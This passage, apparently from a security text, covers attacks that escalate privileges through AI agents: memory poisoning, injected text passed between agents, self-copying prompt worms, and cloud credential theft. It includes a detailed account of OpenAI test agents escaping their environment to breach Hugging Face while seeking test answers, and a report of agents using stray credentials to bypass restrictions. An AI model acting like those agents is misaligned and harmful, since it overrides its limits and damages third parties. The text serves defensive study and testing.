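The attacker's text usually got into memory. Four of the systems stored the unrefined text in some form in nearly every run, but Graphiti retrieved it for only a third of later tasks. In one run, Graphiti had saved the text word for word, but its search returned only short facts that omitted it.

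Letta has a core memory that goes into every session. The unrefined text influenced 15.3% of later tasks with Letta, but those tasks came from only 16.7% of the runs. In those runs, it seems to have influenced most later tasks. In a test with mixed tasks and no earlier memories, the rate was still about 15% after more than 30 sessions. With the 50 earlier conversations, the rate fell to zero, perhaps because genuine memories affected what Letta promoted to core memory.

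Earlier memories reduced the attack's success with all five systems, which supports Sunil and colleagues' finding on a larger scale. The low rates per task can still add up. With Memora, the agent obeyed the planted text in 5.3% of tasks, but at least once in 45% of runs.

Some other attacks look weaker outside the laboratory. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) notes that one earlier attack required an agent to store the same text hundreds of times, which removing duplicates would prevent. But attackers can adapt. *MemPoison* (2026) describes an attack designed to work even when a system saves only selected facts. Dash, Ge and colleagues found in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) that agents that write and retrieve memories more aggressively are easier to exploit.

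Testing only the session in which an agent first reads the planted text can make an attack look much less successful than it is. In Yang and colleagues' tests with Graphiti and the refined text, the agent obeyed immediately in 4.3% of runs but did so in some later session in 30.1%.

### From a low-privilege writer to a high-privilege reader

Poisoning becomes vertical escalation when the reader has more authority than the writer. In a 2025 case involving Supabase, a hosted database service, text in a support ticket reached a developer's agent that had broad rights over the database. Anyone who could file a ticket could therefore try to use the developer's rights, with the agent as a confused deputy.

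AgentFlayer, another attack from 2025, followed a similar path. According to Brodt and colleagues, it went from a ticket in Jira, a program for tracking work, to the Cursor coding assistant, and ended with the theft of credentials. Ji and colleagues' formal model covers the same step, with retrieval poisoning as one of its five routes to privilege escalation.

At the invented company, the shared notes serve the same role as the ticket table, except that the support agent writes up each ticket first. It may leave out a planted instruction, or it may restate the instruction in its own words, so that the engineering agent receives what looks like a colleague's advice. Labelling each note with its origin would help only if the label stayed on through the rewriting.

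Anyone who can write to a store can potentially do whatever its most powerful reader is allowed to do. If the company later connects a more powerful agent to the shared notes, everyone who can file a ticket gets a route to that agent too, even though their own permissions haven't changed.

### Why deleting the entry may not end the compromise

If staff delete a poisoned memory but leave its source, such as an email, the assistant may read the source again and save the same memory. Retrieval systems often keep a separate index of passages, which can still return text from a deleted document until someone rebuilds the index.

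A search for the original words misses summaries that reword them. MINJA's finished records contain ordinary questions, and Dong and colleagues found that a filter based on the encoder's scores could not separate malicious records from genuine ones because they were too similar.

A poisoned entry can also produce new ones. When an agent follows a planted instruction, the memory system may save a record of the agent doing so, which a later session can retrieve as an apparent precedent. Yang and colleagues tracked these descendants of the original entry. Among the later sessions that retrieved any poisoned text, between 18% and 40% retrieved at least one descendant, depending on the memory system. With refined text, the range was 37% to 63%. The researchers didn't test deletion, but removing only the original entry would have left its descendants in place.

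Restoring the memory from a backup made before the attack removes the planted memory, its copies and any memories derived from it. But a planted memory may have no visible effect for months, so staff may not know how far back to go. Restoring an old backup also discards every genuine memory saved since, and it can't undo what the agent has already done elsewhere, such as sending a file or changing a mail rule.

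### Following a harmless marker

A tester can follow the same path with a marker that combines a random string with an invented fact, such as a fault code for a product the company doesn't sell. A reader can recognise the fact even after a model rewords it. The tester can also add a harmless request, such as ending the next report with a certain word, to see whether any agent acts on the text.

The test needs a store with realistic contents, since an empty one makes poisoning look easier than it is. The tester should plant one marker about a subject with many genuine entries and another about a subject with hardly any.

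| Question | What the tester does | What he records |
|---|---|---|
| Does the store keep the marker? | Files a ticket and waits for the notes, index and memories to update | Whether each holds an exact, reworded or partial copy, or none |
| Who retrieves it? | Has colleagues at different levels of access make related and unrelated requests | Every user and agent whose model input contains it |
| Does anything act on it? | Checks the agents' output and tool calls, in later sessions as well as the first | Each time the chosen word appears |
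| How long does it last? | Continues ordinary work for several dozen sessions | The last session with the marker, and whether it came from the original entry or a later one |
| Does clean-up remove it? | Asks staff to delete it by their usual procedure, then repeats the requests | Any copy that remains or returns |

Yang and colleagues used a language model to recognise reworded copies. A tester can do the same to search a large store, but should check a sample by hand. To separate the original entry from its descendants, the tester saves a copy of the memory before and after the session that first reads the marker. Any poisoned entry missing from the first copy is a descendant.

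At the invented company, the tester should find out whether the engineering agent loads the whole notes file or searches it. If it loads the file, one request is enough to show that the marker reaches the model. If it searches, he needs to try requests on many subjects, worded in different ways.

Staff there would probably delete the ticket first, which leaves the note in place. After they delete the note too, the tester checks whether the engineering agent has saved anything from it in its own memory. He repeats the requests after the next scheduled index rebuild or memory summary, because a surviving copy may restore the marker.

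## From one AI agent to another

At the invented company, the support agent can influence the engineering agent only by writing in the shared notes. Many applications also let agents send each other messages. An agent that reads an attacker's text can then pass it directly to another agent with better tools, so the attack doesn't depend on someone's request retrieving the text from a store.

### How agents hand over work

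Developers split work among several agents so that each one can specialise in a few tools. Often one agent, the orchestrator, breaks the user's request into parts, writes an instruction for each part in plain language and reads the replies to decide which agent should act next. Other systems run the agents in a fixed order, let any agent message any other, or broadcast every message to all agents.

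*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) divides the content of the replies that agents send to the orchestrator into data, such as the text of a file, and metadata, such as error messages and progress reports. The orchestrator relies on the metadata to choose its next step. Both arrive as text, so if a file contains a sentence that looks like an error message, the agent that reads the file may report it as a real error.

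An agent often treats another agent's message as authorised because its developer told it to carry out tasks from the other agents, and nearly all of those tasks are legitimate. The message doesn't show whether the request came from the user or from a web page, especially if the sending agent has reworded it. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that agent software can present untrusted text to a second agent as if the user had written it.

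### A weak agent asks a strong one for help

Ji and colleagues give an example with two agents, one that reads text messages and one that manages the system's settings.

1. **Attacker to message.** The attacker sends a text message with an instruction to have the settings agent uninstall Slack, a work chat program.
2. **Message to weak agent.** The user asks the first agent to read the new message.
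3. **Weak agent to strong agent.** The first agent has no tool for removing programs, so it forwards the request.
4. **Strong agent to tool.** The settings agent calls the uninstall tool, which it has permission to use.

In the example, the researchers' defence blocks the last step. Ordinary permission checks would allow every step, because none of them checks whether a stranger who sends a text message may remove programs.

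This is the confused deputy problem spread over two agents. In Hardy's story, the user gave the file name directly to the compiler. Here the stranger never contacts the deputy, which is the settings agent, and an investigator reading its log finds an ordinary request from another agent.

Ji and colleagues also describe a related problem from Android phones, called collusion, in which two apps combine their permissions. If one app can read credentials and the other can access the internet, together they can steal the credentials. Agents that exchange messages freely can do the same.

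The two-agent attack worked on several versions of two agent frameworks, AutoGen and MetaGPT, with both broadcast and direct messages. The researchers don't report how often it succeeded.

### A false error message that gets code run

Triedman and colleagues measured success rates for an attack that uses the orchestrator's reliance on error messages. The user asks the system to open a file that the attacker controls. The file contains a false error message that the contents can be seen only by running the file as a program. The file-reading agent can't run programs, so it reports the error. The orchestrator then looks for a way around the problem and asks the code-running agent to run the file.

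The researchers tested three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, MetaGPT and Crew AI, with settings close to the defaults. In the main test, the user's request for a web page led the system to download the attacker's file. They counted an attack as successful if the system tried to run a program that would give the attacker remote control of the machine. They combined three wordings of the error message with two wordings of the user's request and ran each combination ten times.

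| Framework and how it chooses the next agent | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, orchestrator with a task list | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, orchestrator without one | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, fixed order | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| Crew AI, default | 62% | 43% | not tested | not tested |
| MetaGPT, default | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

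The paper also gives averages of 45% to 64% for the five set-ups, but the averages for AutoGen are lower than the paper's per-model figures imply. The figures in the table are safer to use.

When a user asked directly for malicious code to be run, GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never ran it. In tests with the false error message, the same model ran the code 58% to 90% of the time. Its training to refuse harmful requests gave little protection here because the orchestrator had asked it to open a file for the user.

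Three injection texts from earlier research succeeded only 0% or 1% of the time on these systems, which shows that well-known injection phrases are a poor test of a multi-agent system. The attack by Triedman and colleagues is indirect prompt injection under the definition used here, because a model follows directions that a stranger put in a file, though they conclude that it is different in kind.

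Success rates varied greatly with how the attack was delivered. When a single web page held both the false error and the program, the attack succeeded in about a fifth of AutoGen runs on average. A screenshot of the text worked in up to 65% of runs, depending on the model. With GPT-4o, MetaGPT was very vulnerable to the web page but ran a malicious file already on the machine in only 8% of tests. All four models date from 2024, so the rates may be quite different today.

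Some runs show why one agent's refusal may not stop an attack. In an AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote some, with a comment that nobody should execute it, and the code-running agent executed it. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and put warnings in the code, but reported success to the orchestrator, which told it to run the program.

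An orchestrator is useful because it tries another way when one agent fails. It may do the same when an agent refuses, unless the developer has it handle refusals separately. A tester should therefore judge the outcome for the whole system and not stop at the first refusal.

### Requests from a peer, a document and a user

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of getting a model to install malware. In the first, a user typed the malicious instructions to an agent that could run commands. In the second, an innocent user asked a question and the agent retrieved a document with the instructions hidden in it. In the third, one agent retrieved the document and asked a second agent, which could run commands, to follow the document's instructions.

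The researchers tested 18 models that were current in July 2025. They used six versions of the malicious instructions, with up to three runs of each, and called a model vulnerable if the malware ran even once. Seventeen models were vulnerable when the instructions came from the user, 15 when they came from a document and all 18 when they came from another agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 resisted only the instructions in the document, while Llama 4 resisted those from both the document and the user. Whenever the attack succeeded through a document or another agent, the user still received a correct answer to the original question.

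These counts include any model that failed at least once in 18 attempts, so they show how many models can fail but not how often they do. The reported success rates for the most effective wordings were 77.8% through a document and 100% through a peer.

They attribute the difference to trust between agents, saying that models apply weaker safety rules to other agents than to people, but the experiment doesn't establish this. The second agent's only job was to carry out the first agent's instructions and return the output, so its model may have been doing what its developer had asked. The study didn't test whether the same agent would carry out the same command from a person, which would be needed to separate the two explanations. The danger is the same under either explanation for a company that has built an agent to carry out other agents' requests.

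In a follow-up test, the second agent made the system safer. The researchers replaced the general command tool with one meant only to check whether a network address responds. Three models, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, still ran the malware when the instructions came from a user or a document, because they passed the attacker's extra command to the tool along with the address. None of them ran it when the request came through a peer agent, because the second agent took only the address from the message and passed that to the tool.

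That protection depended on the tool. When the agents had a file-search program that can also run commands, all three models failed again, even in the two-agent system. A developer therefore has to check everything a tool can do, including options unrelated to the reason for installing it.

### Agents that recruit each other by default

A widely used commercial product had the same weakness. ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle support tickets and other internal work, and Now Assist is its set of AI agents. Aaron Costello, then head of security research at AppOmni, found that someone who was only allowed to create tickets could use these agents to read tickets they had no permission to see.

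Now Assist has a feature called agent discovery, which lets an agent that can't finish a task get help from others. Three default settings made it available:

- Both of the language models that customers could choose supported discovery.
- Agents published to the same chat channel joined the same team automatically.
- Every published agent was "discoverable", meaning that the software could find it and give it work.

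Costello set up two of ServiceNow's standard agents. One categorised and summarised tickets, and the other could read, create and change records. Using a low-privilege account, he wrote a ticket whose description contained instructions to copy the text of a confidential ticket into his own. Acting as an administrator, he then asked the first agent to deal with the ticket. That agent couldn't copy the text itself, so the software brought in the second agent, which did. The low-privilege user could then read the confidential text in his own ticket.

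Now Assist agents normally run with the permissions of the user who starts the conversation, here the administrator, so neither agent needed to gain any permissions. The harmless agent only lacked a suitable tool, and agent discovery found another agent that had one. The attacker therefore didn't have to know which agent could make the copy.

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, the agents gave a malicious user the administrator role and emailed the contents of records to an outside address.

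ServiceNow told Costello that the product was behaving as intended and updated its documentation. He agreed that this wasn't a bug. The Hacker News' *ServiceNow AI Agents Can Be Tricked* (2025) quotes him calling it "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". The attack is still escalation, because the author of a ticket obtained text that the access rules had denied him. Because ServiceNow treats this as a configuration problem, each customer has to find and change the settings.

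The attack works only if the agents' tools run without human approval. AppOmni recommends requiring approval for any tool that changes records or sends email. It also recommends putting agents in separate teams by task, so that a harmless agent can't call on a powerful one, and monitoring agents' conversations, which a product it sells does.

### Prompts that copy themselves

These attacks end when the stronger agent has done what the attacker wanted, but a worm keeps spreading because its text also includes an instruction for each agent to copy the text into whatever it sends next.

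Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated Morris II, the first well-known attack that spreads between AI agents, in March 2024. It targeted email assistants that search old messages to help write new ones. The attacker sends one email, which the recipient's assistant stores. If the assistant retrieves that email when drafting a reply, the text planted in it makes the assistant leak private data and copy the text into the reply. The next recipient's assistant stores that message, and the process repeats. Brodt and colleagues, including Nassi, point out that a single injection can then compromise many users.

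The worm was tested in a simulated company. According to Triedman and colleagues, its success depended on the model and on how the assistant searched old email. Cohen's team also built a filter that compared each new email with earlier ones in the conversation to look for repetition, since such a worm has to reproduce its own text.

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) studied how planted text copies itself between agents in the same application. The first agent in a line read an email, PDF or web page, and each of the others refined the result and passed it on. The planted text assigned each agent a task that suited its tools and included a space for collecting data along the way. Stealing data, for example, took three agents working together, none of which could have completed the theft alone. The infected reader passed the text to an agent that could open a file of customer details.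 That agent added the details to the text and passed everything to a third agent, which could write code to send them out.

The experiments used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo with 120 user requests, and compared the self-copying text with text that only tried to get the first agent to pass on an instruction. When every agent received the full message history, the self-copying text usually did better, though for data theft it lost its advantage as the number of agents grew. When each agent received only part of the history from earlier agents, the self-copying text succeeded about 20% less often, because the attack ended if any agent failed to pass the text on. The non-copying text rarely got past the second agent.

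GPT-3.5 Turbo was harder to infect than the more capable GPT-4o. It often made mistakes or copied the planted text incompletely. When attacks on GPT-4o failed, it was mostly because the model ignored the planted text, but once infected it carried out the attacker's tasks more accurately than GPT-3.5 Turbo. Lee and Tiwari also tried marking each message as coming from an agent, which wasn't enough on its own but worked well with other defences.

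Later worms have hidden in places where they last longer. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes a message that gets an agent to change its configuration file, which the software loads at the start of every session. From then on, the agent sends the worm's text to its peers whenever it replies in a shared channel. If a peer doesn't accept the text at first, the infected agent continues the conversation and tries again. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes a worm that uses saved files to spread between agent frameworks without any user action.

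### When a self-copying prompt can spread

Whether such a prompt dies out depends on how many other agents each infected agent goes on to infect. The average, *R*, is

*R* = *c* × *p*,

where *c* is the number of agents that an infected agent contacts and *p* is the chance that each contact leads to an infection.

If each infected agent contacts four others and the chance is 0.3, *R* is 1.2. Each round of infections is then larger than the last on average, so the prompt can spread. If the chance is 0.15, *R* is 0.6 and each round is smaller. The first agent infects 0.6 others on average, those infect 0.6² = 0.36, and so on. Counting the first agent, the expected total is

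1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1/(1 − *R*) = 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 agents.

The size of any single outbreak depends heavily on chance. When *R* is 0.6, the first agent infects no others about half the time, but a few outbreaks grow well beyond 2.5 agents. When *R* is 1.2, about 60% of outbreaks that begin with one agent still die out, and the rest grow until there are no agents left to infect.

The formula assumes that every infected agent makes the same number of contacts, that each contact is with an agent not yet infected, and that the chance of infection is always the same. It also assumes that each agent passes the prompt on during one limited period. The percentages for single outbreaks also assume that the result of one contact doesn't affect another.

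Real systems depart from these assumptions. An agent often messages the same few others, which slows the spread. Agents built on the same model also tend to respond alike, so a wording that works on one may work on nearly all. A company might measure a low average chance of success across many wordings and still be exposed to one that almost always succeeds.

How long an agent stays infected also matters. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites Kephart and White's early model of computer viruses, in which an infection persists only if it spreads fast enough relative to the rate at which machines are cured. Curing an agent might mean clearing its memory or restoring its configuration. Suppose an infected agent contacts one new agent a day, with a 0.15 chance of infecting it. *R* is 0.15 if staff clean the infected agent after one day, and 1.5 if they take ten days.

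Lee and Tiwari's simulations show that the spread of a malicious prompt can depend on how agents retrieve memories. They put 10 to 50 agents in a simulated town where random pairs held short conversations, and infected one agent at the start. Each agent retrieved only three memories at a time, chosen partly by how important the model had rated them. When the prompt also got the model to rate it as important, it infected all 10 agents in the smallest town after 4.7 turns on average, and all 50 in the largest after about 11. Without the inflated rating, the number of infected agents soon fell to zero.

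If each agent talks to one partner per turn, the number of infected agents can at most double each turn, so infecting a town of 10 takes at least four turns. The average of 4.7 turns is close to that minimum, which suggests that most conversations with an infected agent passed on the prompt.

The connections between agents affect *R* as much as the model does. When agents are connected in a line, each one sends messages to only one other, so *R* can't exceed 1. Even if each agent passes the text on 80% of the time, it reaches the end of a five-agent line in only 41% of attempts. When every message goes to ten other agents, *R* is 1.5 even if each recipient passes the text on only 15% of the time.

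*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* reports that 10 of 15 academic designs for trading with language models pass free text between agents. It recommends that developers treat messages from other agents as data and limit how many agents each one can contact. In the first example above, reducing each agent's contacts from four to three would lower *R* from 1.2 to 0.9. The prompt would eventually stop spreading, but the average outbreak would still reach ten agents.

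### Testing messages between agents

The tester first adds the message routes between agents to the access graph. He needs the logs as well as the design documents, because features like agent discovery can create unplanned connections.

Next, he measures how much the source of a request matters. At the invented company, he could ask the engineering agent to create an empty file with a random name, and deliver the request in four ways:

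1. An authorised employee types it.
2. A document that the agent reads contains it.
3. The support agent sends it as a message.
4. The support agent reports a false error and gives creating the file as the remedy.

He keeps the engineering agent's model, instructions and tools the same and makes several dozen attempts each way. If the agent complies more often when the request comes from the support agent than when it comes from the document, the company knows that the path between agents makes an attack easier. The employee's request provides the comparison missing from Lupinacci and colleagues' study.

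To test a request that looks dangerous, the tester can borrow a method from Triedman and colleagues. They changed the code-running agent so that it wrote a unique string to a file instead of running the attacker's program. The models still faced a realistic decision.

He then tests the whole path by putting the request in a ticket and asking the support agent to handle it. For each message, he records what the agent received, what it sent, which agent acted and whose permissions it used. He lets the system finish the task even if an agent refuses, in case the work goes to another agent.

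The tester can estimate *R* without releasing a worm. He gives one agent a text that asks it to include a harmless marker string in its next messages, and has the software hold those messages instead of delivering them. The share of attempts in which the marker appears is an estimate of *p*, and he can get *c* from the logs of ordinary work. He should also count the later sessions that still produce the marker, because each one adds contacts.

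A few dozen attempts may not be enough to rule out spread. Suppose each agent has four contacts and the marker appears in 9 of 60 attempts, so *p* is estimated at 0.15. The best estimate of *R* is then 0.6, but the 95% confidence interval for *p* runs from about 0.08 to 0.26, so *R* could be slightly above 1. An attacker might also find a better wording than the tester did. If the company limits each agent to two contacts, the upper end of the interval gives an *R* of only about 0.5, so *R* could stay below 1 even if the attacker's wording works somewhat better.

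## From the application to its host, cloud account and other customers

An attacker who gets an agent to run his code no longer needs to manipulate a model, because he can use whatever the machine running the code can use. In many AI products, an attacker can reach this point more directly than through a chain of agents, because the products load models that customers upload, open files in dozens of formats and run programs on request.

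### How a worker leads to the rest of the system

A worker is a program that takes such jobs from a queue. Operators usually run it in a container. The container gives the program its own view of the files and network but shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with every other container on the machine. Large services manage their containers with Kubernetes, which runs them across a cluster of machines called nodes. A pod is a small set of containers, often just one, that Kubernetes starts and stops together.

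A worker needs its own account, called a service identity, to fetch jobs and save results. The credentials for that identity are usually accessible from inside the worker. Developers often put keys in environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts, and Kubernetes by default places a token for the pod's identity in a file. On a rented cloud machine, the worker can also request temporary credentials issued to the machine from the metadata service, an address reachable only from that machine. Developers who use the metadata service don't have to store keys, but the service normally can't identify which program on the machine sent a request.

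These credentials may give the attacker access to a storage account, the cluster's controls or a private network, where the attacker can look for more credentials. The attacker may also find other customers' data, since providers often run many customers' jobs on the same machines.

An attacker can sometimes start with a single uploaded file. *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, which Microsoft's AI red team published in January 2025, describes a video-processing product that used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common media library. A specially made video could make the server send requests to internal addresses, a flaw called server-side request forgery (SSRF). An attacker who reaches the metadata service this way may get the machine's credentials. Updating the library removes this flaw, and running it in a container with no network access limits the damage from future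 flaws.

### A dataset that gave away a worker's secrets

Hugging Face runs a website where people publish AI models and datasets. In July 2026, an intruder started from an uploaded dataset and gained administrator rights in the company's production clusters. The company announced the intrusion in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and later published a forensic timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces the timeline's summary, including its count of about 17,600 recovered actions.

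The intruder was a group of AI agents belonging to OpenAI, which has published its own technical report. OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack, with some safeguards turned off. The agents got out of their test environment and looked for the test's answers, which they guessed Hugging Face might store. That goal explains what they took, but the route didn't depend on it. A skilled person could have followed the same route, though probably more slowly.

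The agents worked from a launchpad on Modal, a cloud computing company. One of Modal's customers ran an application that accepted submissions without a login, and the agents exploited it to gain root access inside that customer's container. Modal says its platform's isolation held. The launchpad had no direct network connection to Hugging Face's clusters, so the agents still had to enter through the public website.

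The agents began with the ability to upload a dataset to Hugging Face, which any user has. They used other people's accounts, after finding 14 user tokens with write access in a public dataset. When someone uploads a dataset, Hugging Face's worker processes open it to show its first rows on a web page. A file in HDF5, a format for scientific data, can point to another file for its contents. The agents uploaded an HDF5 file that pointed to the place where the worker's environment variables can be read. The worker opened it and returned the variables, including production credentials, as if they were the first rows of the dataset.

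As with the Tymshare compiler, a program with more authority opened a file that the user had named. At this stage the agents had not run any code at Hugging Face.

They did about eleven and a half hours later. Some dataset descriptions contain templates, which are texts with gaps for a program to fill in. Hugging Face's loader evaluated any expression in a gap without restricting what it could do, so an expression could run commands on the worker.

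The company's first announcement described both flaws as ways to run code, but the later summary describes the HDF5 flaw as a way to read files. The correction matters for defence because measures that stop untrusted code from running would have blocked the other flaw, but an attacker could still have used the HDF5 flaw to read every secret in the worker's environment.

The agents then installed a script on the workers that fetched new instructions every five seconds from a public Hugging Face dataset and uploaded the results there. Hugging Face workers normally read and write Hugging Face datasets, so a rule that checks only destinations would not have flagged this traffic. Mandiant's testers had the same advantage when they sent code to a GitHub account. By the end, the agents had run code on 41 dataset workers.

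### What each credential added

| What the agents obtained | Where it was | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Production tokens and cloud storage keys | The worker's environment | Rows of private datasets; a storage bucket |
| Temporary credentials of the node | The metadata service | Details of that node and its pod |
| Tokens for other identities in the cluster | Kubernetes, on request from a worker | A privileged container, and through it root on the node |
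| 136 production keys | One secret object in the cluster | The keys for the next two rows, among others |
| A reusable key for the company's private network (VPN) | Among the 136 | Outside machines could join the network |
| The credential of an internal connector | Among the 136 | Administrator rights in connected clusters |
| A key for signing identity tokens | Production secrets | Forged tokens, one of which fetched a 731 MB private file |
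| The private key of a code repository integration | Production secrets | Four private repositories, with permission to change code |

According to trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*, nearly every step after the first code execution used credentials that the system was built to accept or permissions that somebody had granted. For example, one agent used a worker's credential to read rows from a private dataset, so the credential can't have been limited to the dataset the worker was processing. Hugging Face's access rules stopped customers from requesting each other's data, but the worker could request data belonging to more than one customer.

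The largest single gain came from the secret object. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the agents gained root on a node at 19:53 UTC on 11 July and read the object's 136 keys half an hour later, a little over four hours after their first command ran. Because the keys were stored together, anyone with permission to read the object could use all of them, although a program that needed one key presumably did not need the other 135.

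The connector credential was more dangerous than most because several clusters accepted it and it belonged to a Kubernetes group with unlimited rights. Sources disagree about what access it gave the agents. Hugging Face, as quoted by trackr.live, said the agents had full administrator rights on two clusters within one second. OpenAI reports administrator-equivalent access to one connected cluster and a privileged pod in another. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because anyone who can create a privileged pod with the host machine's files attached can take over that machine.

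The VPN key was meant for machines that run automated tests. Tailscale (2026), the company that makes the VPN, says the agents copied the key to outside machines and used it to enrol 181 nodes, each with the same access as a real test machine. The agents didn't need to find a flaw in the VPN. Tailscale argues that the key was unnecessary, because a test machine can prove its identity through the cloud provider instead of storing a long-lived key.

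A signing key is more useful to an attacker than any stolen token because, as SecureLayer7 explains, he can use it to make correctly signed tokens whenever he wants. A stolen token gives him only one identity, and only until it expires or someone revokes it.

In under 13 hours, OpenAI calculates, the agents went from running code in one pod to administrative and machine-level access in several clusters.

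### How far access went and what slowed it

Hugging Face found that the agents had read the contents of only five customer datasets, all apparently related to the tests they were trying to pass. The only customer records the agents read were operational data tied to search queries. The company found no tampering with public models or datasets, and verified that its published packages and container images were clean.

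These figures describe what the agents sought, but they could have reached much more. They held credentials for production databases, several clouds and the company's messaging platform, plus dozens of keys for other firms' services. In one private repository they changed code and proposed merging the change, which triggered an automated build that ran their code. The change was never released. An attacker who wanted to steal customers' data or alter software that other companies install would have started with the same access and used it differently.

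Several controls slowed the agents down. One agent obtained a node's temporary credentials and tried to list the rest of the cluster and read its secrets, but Kubernetes denied the requests because the node's identity only had access to the node and its pod. Other agents later got the secrets through identities with wider permissions.

The code repositories accepted a valid key only from inside the company's network. The agents found the repository key on the evening of 11 July and downloaded the code in the early hours of 13 July, after connecting their launchpad to the VPN. The network restriction probably accounts for some of the 29-hour gap, although the agents were also working elsewhere during that time.

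SecureLayer7 points out that the company could have stopped the agents by having its cluster reject pods that ask for control over the underlying machine. That would have limited the agents to lower privileges. Instead, they spread across eleven nodes using pods that restarted themselves, so deleting the pods alone would not have removed the agents.

### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort through security alerts, and the company says it revealed the compromise by connecting separate signals. By then, the agents had moved through several clusters over a weekend. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that the system had rated the alerts too low and that nobody connected them during the attack. Elastic, which sells detection software, says its existing rules already watch for this kind of behaviour. If so, the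 harder problem was recognising that several alerts were part of one attack.

The investigators wanted language models to analyse the agents' actions, but the commercial models they tried first refused because the logs were full of attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on their own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

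OpenAI had earlier warnings but didn't connect them. On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported that something in the research environment was scanning the network. Staff traced the scan to the hacking tests and advised that the tests could continue. On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory, the service that supplied the test environment with software packages. The responders rebuilt it, and the tests resumed two days later. The agents then found another flaw in the same service and used it to reach the internet.

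OpenAI stopped the tests on 19 July after an alert triggered by agents attacking its own systems. The intrusion into Hugging Face had ended six days earlier. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside provider. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the intrusion, so it was likely that both companies were investigating the same intruder.

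### What both companies changed

Hugging Face fixed both flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the compromised nodes and replaced the affected credentials. It also set stricter rules for which pods its clusters will start, and arranged for serious alerts to reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. Fixing the flaws closed the way in that the agents used. The pod rules will matter more if an attacker finds another way in, because they apply to any worker, however it was compromised.

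OpenAI removed Artifactory from the research environment and required code run by models to execute in small virtual machines with their own kernels. It is adding two separate layers of network control, so a workload that gets past one still has to get past the other. It has also extended the monitoring of its models' written reasoning and connected it to an alarm that can call staff at any hour. OpenAI says this monitoring would have raised an alert more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made that judgement after the attack, when it already knew the signs.

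The separate kernels address a weakness that agents exploited at OpenAI on 19 July. The agents found that the machine beneath their container had a Linux kernel with a recently published flaw. They adapted an existing exploit, got out of the container and became root on the node. At Hugging Face, the agents had used permissions to leave a container, but here they broke the container's isolation. An out-of-date kernel can let an attacker take over the node even if the container has no privileges.

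On the same day, other agents used tokens from a worker's files to read 956 secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Another group found a signing key that earlier agents had stolen and left in a cache that anyone in the environment could read, and used it to make themselves a new administrator token. Clean-up after an intrusion therefore has to include replacing any signing key the intruder could have read, since deleting the intruder's accounts and tokens doesn't prevent the creation of new ones.

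### What Wiz had shown in 2024

Two years earlier, researchers at the cloud security firm Wiz had found a similar route at Hugging Face. They uploaded a model in pickle, a Python file format that can run code when a program loads it. When the company's hosted service loaded the model to answer a query, their code ran in a pod. They got the node's credentials from the metadata service, used them to query the cluster, and found secrets that could have helped an attacker reach other customers' data.

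Wiz also tested the part of the site that builds and hosts customers' small applications. Code that ran during a build could write to a container image registry shared by many customers. An attacker could have replaced another customer's image and waited for the site to run it. Like the build cache in the Cline case, the registry linked people who were otherwise unconnected.

Hugging Face worked with Wiz and dealt with the reported problems before the research came out in April 2024. Wiz's main advice for this kind of cluster was to keep pods from reaching the metadata service.

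In 2026 the way in was through dataset previews instead of model loading, but workers could again get a node's credentials from the metadata service. The 2024 repair may have covered only the services that Wiz had tested. The node's identity gave less access the second time, at least to the agent whose requests Kubernetes refused. In both cases, a file from a stranger controlled a worker that had access to far more than that file.

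A company that processes files in many formats should expect more flaws like these. Scanning uploaded models for dangerous pickle files would not have caught an HDF5 file that pointed to the wrong location. Limiting what a worker can reach protects against both kinds of file, and against flaws in formats nobody has examined yet.

### Permissions that arrive by default

Customers of a cloud AI service may not choose the identity their code runs under. In 2026, Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, studied agents that customers deploy on Google Cloud's Vertex AI, where Google automatically gives each agent a service identity. The researchers deployed an agent whose code requested that identity's credentials from the metadata service. With those credentials, they could read all the storage buckets in the customer's project.

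The finding shows what an outsider would gain by taking control of an agent, but not how he would get in, because the researchers controlled the agent's code from the start. One possible way in is a poisoned package. With the default permissions, whoever controls one agent can access everything the project stores, even if the agent only answers questions about opening hours. Google revised its documentation and advised customers to replace the default identity with one of their own that has fewer permissions. Customers have to make that change themselves, much as ServiceNow's customers do with agent discovery.

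### Agents that use credentials nobody gave them

A credential within an agent's reach is a risk even without an attacker. In a test reported in 2026, Irregular, a security firm that tests AI models, gave agents routine office tasks in a simulated company, with no planted instructions and no request for an attack. When access restrictions blocked them, some agents used credentials they had come across to bypass the restrictions.

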